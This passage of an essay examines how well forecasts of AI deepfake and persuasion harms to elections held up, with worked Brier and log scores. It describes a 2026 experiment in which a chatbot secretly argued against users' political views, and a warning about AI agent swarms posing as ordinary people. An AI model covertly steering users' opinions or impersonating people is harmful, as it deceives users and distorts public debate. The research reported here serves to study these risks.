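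Another Manifold market, *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt*, was about whether someone would use a fake recording as dirt on a political opponent in 2024. It required the opposing party, or a news organisation aligned with it, to use the recording against its target. Traders still disagreed about which cases counted, and the market closed as "No". The best-worded question concerns ability. Manifold traders have put an 81% chance on instant deepfakes of anyone being possible by the end of 2027. The tool has to work for any person from at most 50 ordinary pictures, and outsiders must be able to get an image for $100 or less. The question therefore covers access, which few news stories about deepfakes did.

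#### Keeping score

Once the answer is settled, anyone can work out a forecast's Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) and average it over many forecasts. If the answer to the scandal question is "No", the traders' 26% earns

$$(0.26 - 0)^2 \approx 0.07$$

and if it is "Yes", it earns $(0.26 - 1)^2 \approx 0.55$.

Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. Stating 30% gives an expected score of $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. Stating 80% to attract news coverage gives 0.46, and stating 5% to sound level-headed gives 0.27.

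Metaculus has closed several questions about deepfakes besides the 2018 one about a candidate. *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) was about whether a harmful deepfake would make the front page of a major news source. *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) concerned influence operations in the 2024 US election, and *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) covered candidates in the G20 countries who might blame a deepfake for their defeat.

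| Question | Final estimate of "Yes" | Answer | Brier score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a US candidate passes 2 million views, 2018 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 63.2 |
| Harmful deepfake makes a major front page, 2023 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 | 30.8 |
| Meta reports AI-driven operation in the 2024 US election | 66% | No | 0.44 | −83.7 |
| G20 politician blames defeat on a deepfake, before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | −51.7 |

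The last row looks like a triumph, but most of the uncertainty had gone by the time the crowd reached 1%. Metaculus's baseline score takes in the whole life of a question. It is 100 for constant certainty in the right answer, 0 for a constant 50%, and negative for anything worse:

$$\text{baseline score} = 100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability given to the answer that turned out to be right. A forecaster who gave "No" about 35% throughout, and so "Yes" about 65%, would score −51.7. The average baseline score over the four questions is −10, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Four questions are too few to judge a crowd, but in both bad misses the crowd expected more trouble than occurred.

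Forecasts of what AI can do have sometimes erred in the opposite direction, by being too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI about a 2% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems from two companies reached that level in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimate the technology can still overestimate its harm, because the harm also depends on many other factors.

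### Warnings that change the outcome

In September 2019 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank whose researchers worked on protecting elections, asked readers to imagine a deepfake of a candidate appearing the night before a vote. If nothing like that happens, the forecaster can say the warning worked, as Meneses argued about 2020, and a critic can say there was never much danger.

When a warning might prompt action that prevents the harm, the forecaster does best to give two probabilities beforehand, say 20% if platforms and legislators do nothing and 5% if they act. Suppose they act and the election is quiet. The 5% earns a good score, but nobody can score the 20%, so a forecaster could set it as high as they liked. The problem shrinks over many elections, because some countries will act and others won't, which allows both kinds of forecast to be scored.

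Comparing places that took precautions with places that didn't can still mislead. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to stop computers from failing when the date changed. Little went wrong, and countries that had spent much less also had few problems. Sceptics concluded that the money had been wasted, while defenders replied that the countries that spent less were using software others had already repaired. Platform rules complicate comparisons between elections in the same way, because a rule that Facebook adopts in response to American concerns usually also applies in countries that never had those concerns.

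Warnings can also do harm. Ternovski and his colleagues found that a warning made people doubt a genuine clip, so even a warning that stops some fakes may leave voters worse informed.

### Quiet years

Some dangers are unlikely but would be very harmful, and one election in which they don't occur is only weak evidence against them. Suppose one forecaster thinks each national election has a 5% chance that a deepfake will decide it, and another thinks 0.5%. An election without such a deepfake has a 95% chance under the first forecast and a 99.5% chance under the second, so it would take about 50 of them in a row to favour the second forecast by ten to one.

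Pooling elections from many countries tests such forecasts faster. Sam Stockwell's team at the Alan Turing Institute listed 112 national elections from January 2023 to the end of 2024. If a deepfake had a 5% chance of deciding each one, we should expect five or six such cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. If the chance per election were 0.5%, the chance of seeing none would be 57%. Even if the disputed Slovak case counts as decisive, the chance of seeing one or fewer at the 5% rate is only about 2%. This calculation treats all elections as equally attractive targets and assumes that people would recognise a decisive deepfake, which is doubtful. Still, the record is strong evidence against the 5% estimate and hardly any evidence against the 0.5% estimate.

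A 0.5% chance of harm can justify a precaution. If a measure costs $10 million and halves the risk, it pays for itself when the harm would cost more than $4 billion. Critics fairly object that this reasoning could justify spending on almost any imaginable disaster. Comparing the measure with what the same money would do about other unlikely dangers answers the objection, and the comparison requires a probability from the person giving the warning.

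The Brier score barely distinguishes between low forecasts for rare events. Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official* asked whether such a fake would directly lead to a military incident involving US troops by 7 October 2025. Traders gave this an 11% chance that September, and Manifold closed it as "No", for a Brier score of 0.01. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001, and a forecast of 0% would have scored a perfect 0. The difference between 1% and never matters a great deal to a military planner, but it changes the score by only 0.0001. A logarithmic score like Metaculus's does better because its penalty for saying 0% and being wrong is unlimited. Forecasters can also predict smaller events that ought to come first and that happen often enough to score, such as an official acting on a cloned voice for an hour before discovering the fraud.

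### The wrong date or the wrong user

*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed reasons why AI might become more persuasive than people. It could draft many replies and choose the best, would never tire, and had no reputation to protect. Experiments in 2026 supported the prediction about AI's ability to persuade. Forecasters who expected convincing fakes of politicians were also right about what AI could do, but they misjudged who would make the fakes and when.

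Věra Jourová, a European Commission official, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", but the Munich Security Conference found that through September 2024 it had been less common and less effective than most people expected. People certainly made deepfakes, and Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 231 from the 2024 US campaign in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's collection, candidates or their supporters used AI in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently wanted to improve their campaign material rather than mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out his typed messages. Indicator thought that political AI mostly entertained people who were already fierce partisans.

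Some people correctly predicted that the worst fears about AI would not come true in the 2024 U.S. election. Lindsay and Dale (2024) made this prediction in *5 Predictions About How AI Will (and Won't) Affect the 2024 U.S. Election*, drawing on their experience in campaign technology, and added that AI might help campaigns reach more voters.

Early warnings about deepfakes were wrong about when they would be used and by whom, and those errors mattered because they affected how people prepared. Being right about the tools may have given people time to prepare, but legislators who imagined a secret fake on the eve of a vote wrote laws like the one in Texas, whose 30-day window did not cover the advertisements of June 2026.

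In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason why forecasts get timing wrong. They argue that an invention's effects depend on how fast organisations adapt to it, and that organisations usually adapt much more slowly than the invention improves. In the classic example, from the economic historian Paul David, American factories took about 40 years after the first power stations opened to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

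The argument fits deepfakes fairly well up to 2024 but fits the next two years badly, since known spending on AI-made political advertisements in the United States rose from under $50,000 in the 2024 campaign to $187 million in 2026. A campaign consultant can start using a new program the same week, without having to rebuild a factory. So a forecaster who wants to name a date should look at how quickly the people in question took up earlier tools, and not rely on an average for the whole economy.

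### Harms that need fewer steps

Bateman pointed out in July 2020 that "narrowcast" fakes, aimed at one person through a private channel, had "attracted little notice" while politicians worried about a fake that the whole country would see. His main example was a phone call in the cloned voice of a boss or relative, and he noted that victims might blame any flaws on a bad connection.

Voice-cloning fraud could grow faster than election deepfakes because a fraudster only has to convince one person for a few minutes, long enough to get them to send money. If one call in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster who makes 10,000 calls gets paid ten times. A forger who fools one voter in 1,000 usually won't change the result, because thousands of people would have to change their minds by election day. Sexual deepfakes can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees them knows they are fake.

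In a January article published by the University at Buffalo (2026), the forensics researcher Siwei Lyu wrote that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" and was already fuelling fraud on a large scale. He said a few seconds of audio were now enough to make a convincing clone.

Reporters have a good excuse for missing the fraud, because they had no confident forecast of it to report. In February 2020 Bateman consulted more than 30 specialists, who disagreed sharply about the danger. He judged the financial threat low and thought many criminals would stay with simpler tricks. Reporters have less excuse on sexual abuse, because Deeptrace had already counted thousands of cases by 2019. A newsroom that ranked the harms by recorded cases would have put abuse first and elections far below it.

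### How persuasive is AI?

Two 2026 experiments on persuasion seem to contradict each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in typed conversations about British policy. These people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Members of the public rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The debaters shifted these ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

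Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it. They matched it only when the researchers made it reply as a human would, in about 50 words after about a minute and a half, instead of its usual 294 words almost at once. These limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

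When people could give part of a £1 payment to Save the Children, talking with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a kind of covert persuasion that a company might use on its own users. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

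The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be zero.

The researchers had chosen an issue that should come up often and on which few Americans have firm views, and they paid people to chat at least ten times a week. Yet 40% of the secret group never met the argument, even after the team added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. That accounts for only part of the gap. Being in the secret group raised the share of people whose chatbot argued its side at least once by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about

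$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

standard deviations. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the effect, and it would still have been about a fifth of what one open conversation achieved. The rest of the gap probably comes from how slight the secret messages were. They had a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Time may also have mattered, as many people had met the argument weeks before the final survey.

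So both studies can be right. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a 14-minute argument on people who sat down for it, a step that comes after reach in the chain. Velez and colleagues included the problem of getting the argument in front of people. Longer, blunter messages might work better, but users noticed even the gentle ones, rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But the participants knew they were in a study, and the team changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model itself to persuade.

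The effect also fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign seeking votes would have to hold its conversations shortly before the election, when voters are also hearing from everyone else.

Even a 1-point effect can be harmful. In 2020, Biden won three states by a combined total of about 44,000 votes, so about 22,000 people switching sides would have reversed those results. If a secret campaign got one user in 100 to switch, a company would need 2.2 million regular users in those states, a large but conceivable number. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people already hold firm views. If the effect were a tenth as large, the company would need 22 million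 users, more than the number of adults in the three states.

### Warnings about 2028

The most prominent new warning is about groups of AI agents that pose as ordinary people online. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe "swarms" that could coordinate, join communities and create a false impression of what most people think. News reports tied the warning to the 2028 US presidential election.

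The early conditions in the chain look close to certain. AI can argue well in text, and it is easy to access. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which every image, video and audio tool tried produced convincing false election content. Google's Gemini put a visible watermark on its pictures in the spring but no longer did so in October, while OpenAI's ChatGPT had begun to answer requests for such content with cartoons.

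Motive and use are also clear. Ahmed reports that OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation that tried to place almost 100 fake news stories, by seven made-up reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, which gave the operation access to their existing readers.

The warning is weakest in its later conditions. The two persuasion studies tested one person talking to one chatbot, but an AI swarm might instead make an opinion look popular without arguing for it. Neither study tested that, so their results are a reason to be cautious about large effects, but they don't refute the warning.

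A forecaster could make the warning testable by splitting it into two questions. The first is whether, by 31 January 2029, two unconnected organisations will have published evidence that a single operator ran at least 1,000 AI accounts that talked to American voters about the 2028 presidential race. Requiring two organisations avoids the weakness of the Metaculus question about Meta, which depended on what one company chose to announce. The second is whether such a network changed a state's result. The record so far supports a high probability for the first and a low one for the second. A "No" on the first would be informative only if platforms were still looking for such networks and publishing what they found.

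The second question may never have a clear answer, just as nobody can tell whether the Slovak recording swung that election. Researchers could test a narrower question before an election. They could announce how big a shift in opinion would count as large, then have volunteers use a test social network for several weeks, with a swarm added to some of their feeds at random.

### Before printing a forecast

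In April 2024, Fortune published Hetzner (2024), in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*. The experts were two political consultants, who knew more about campaigns than a specialist in image forensics would. But no result in November could have proved "could" wrong. A reporter with one phone call left could have asked them:

- What exactly would have to happen for you to say you were right, and by what date?
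- What probability would you put on it? What would you have said about the last election?
- Who would do it, and why would they choose this over something cheaper?
- How would it reach enough people, and what makes you think they would believe it and act on it?
- Has it happened anywhere yet? If not, what should we see first?
- Does your number assume that platforms and governments respond, and what is it if they don't?
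- What else is the same technology already doing to people?
- Do you sell anything that would protect against this?

Some experts will refuse to give a number, and the reporter can print that too. Others will give a number that makes a poor headline. With such a number, the Fortune story might have begun: "Two political consultants think there is a 2% chance that a deepfake will decide November's election. They know of no national election where that has clearly happened." The 2% is invented, but readers could have checked a real estimate after the election.
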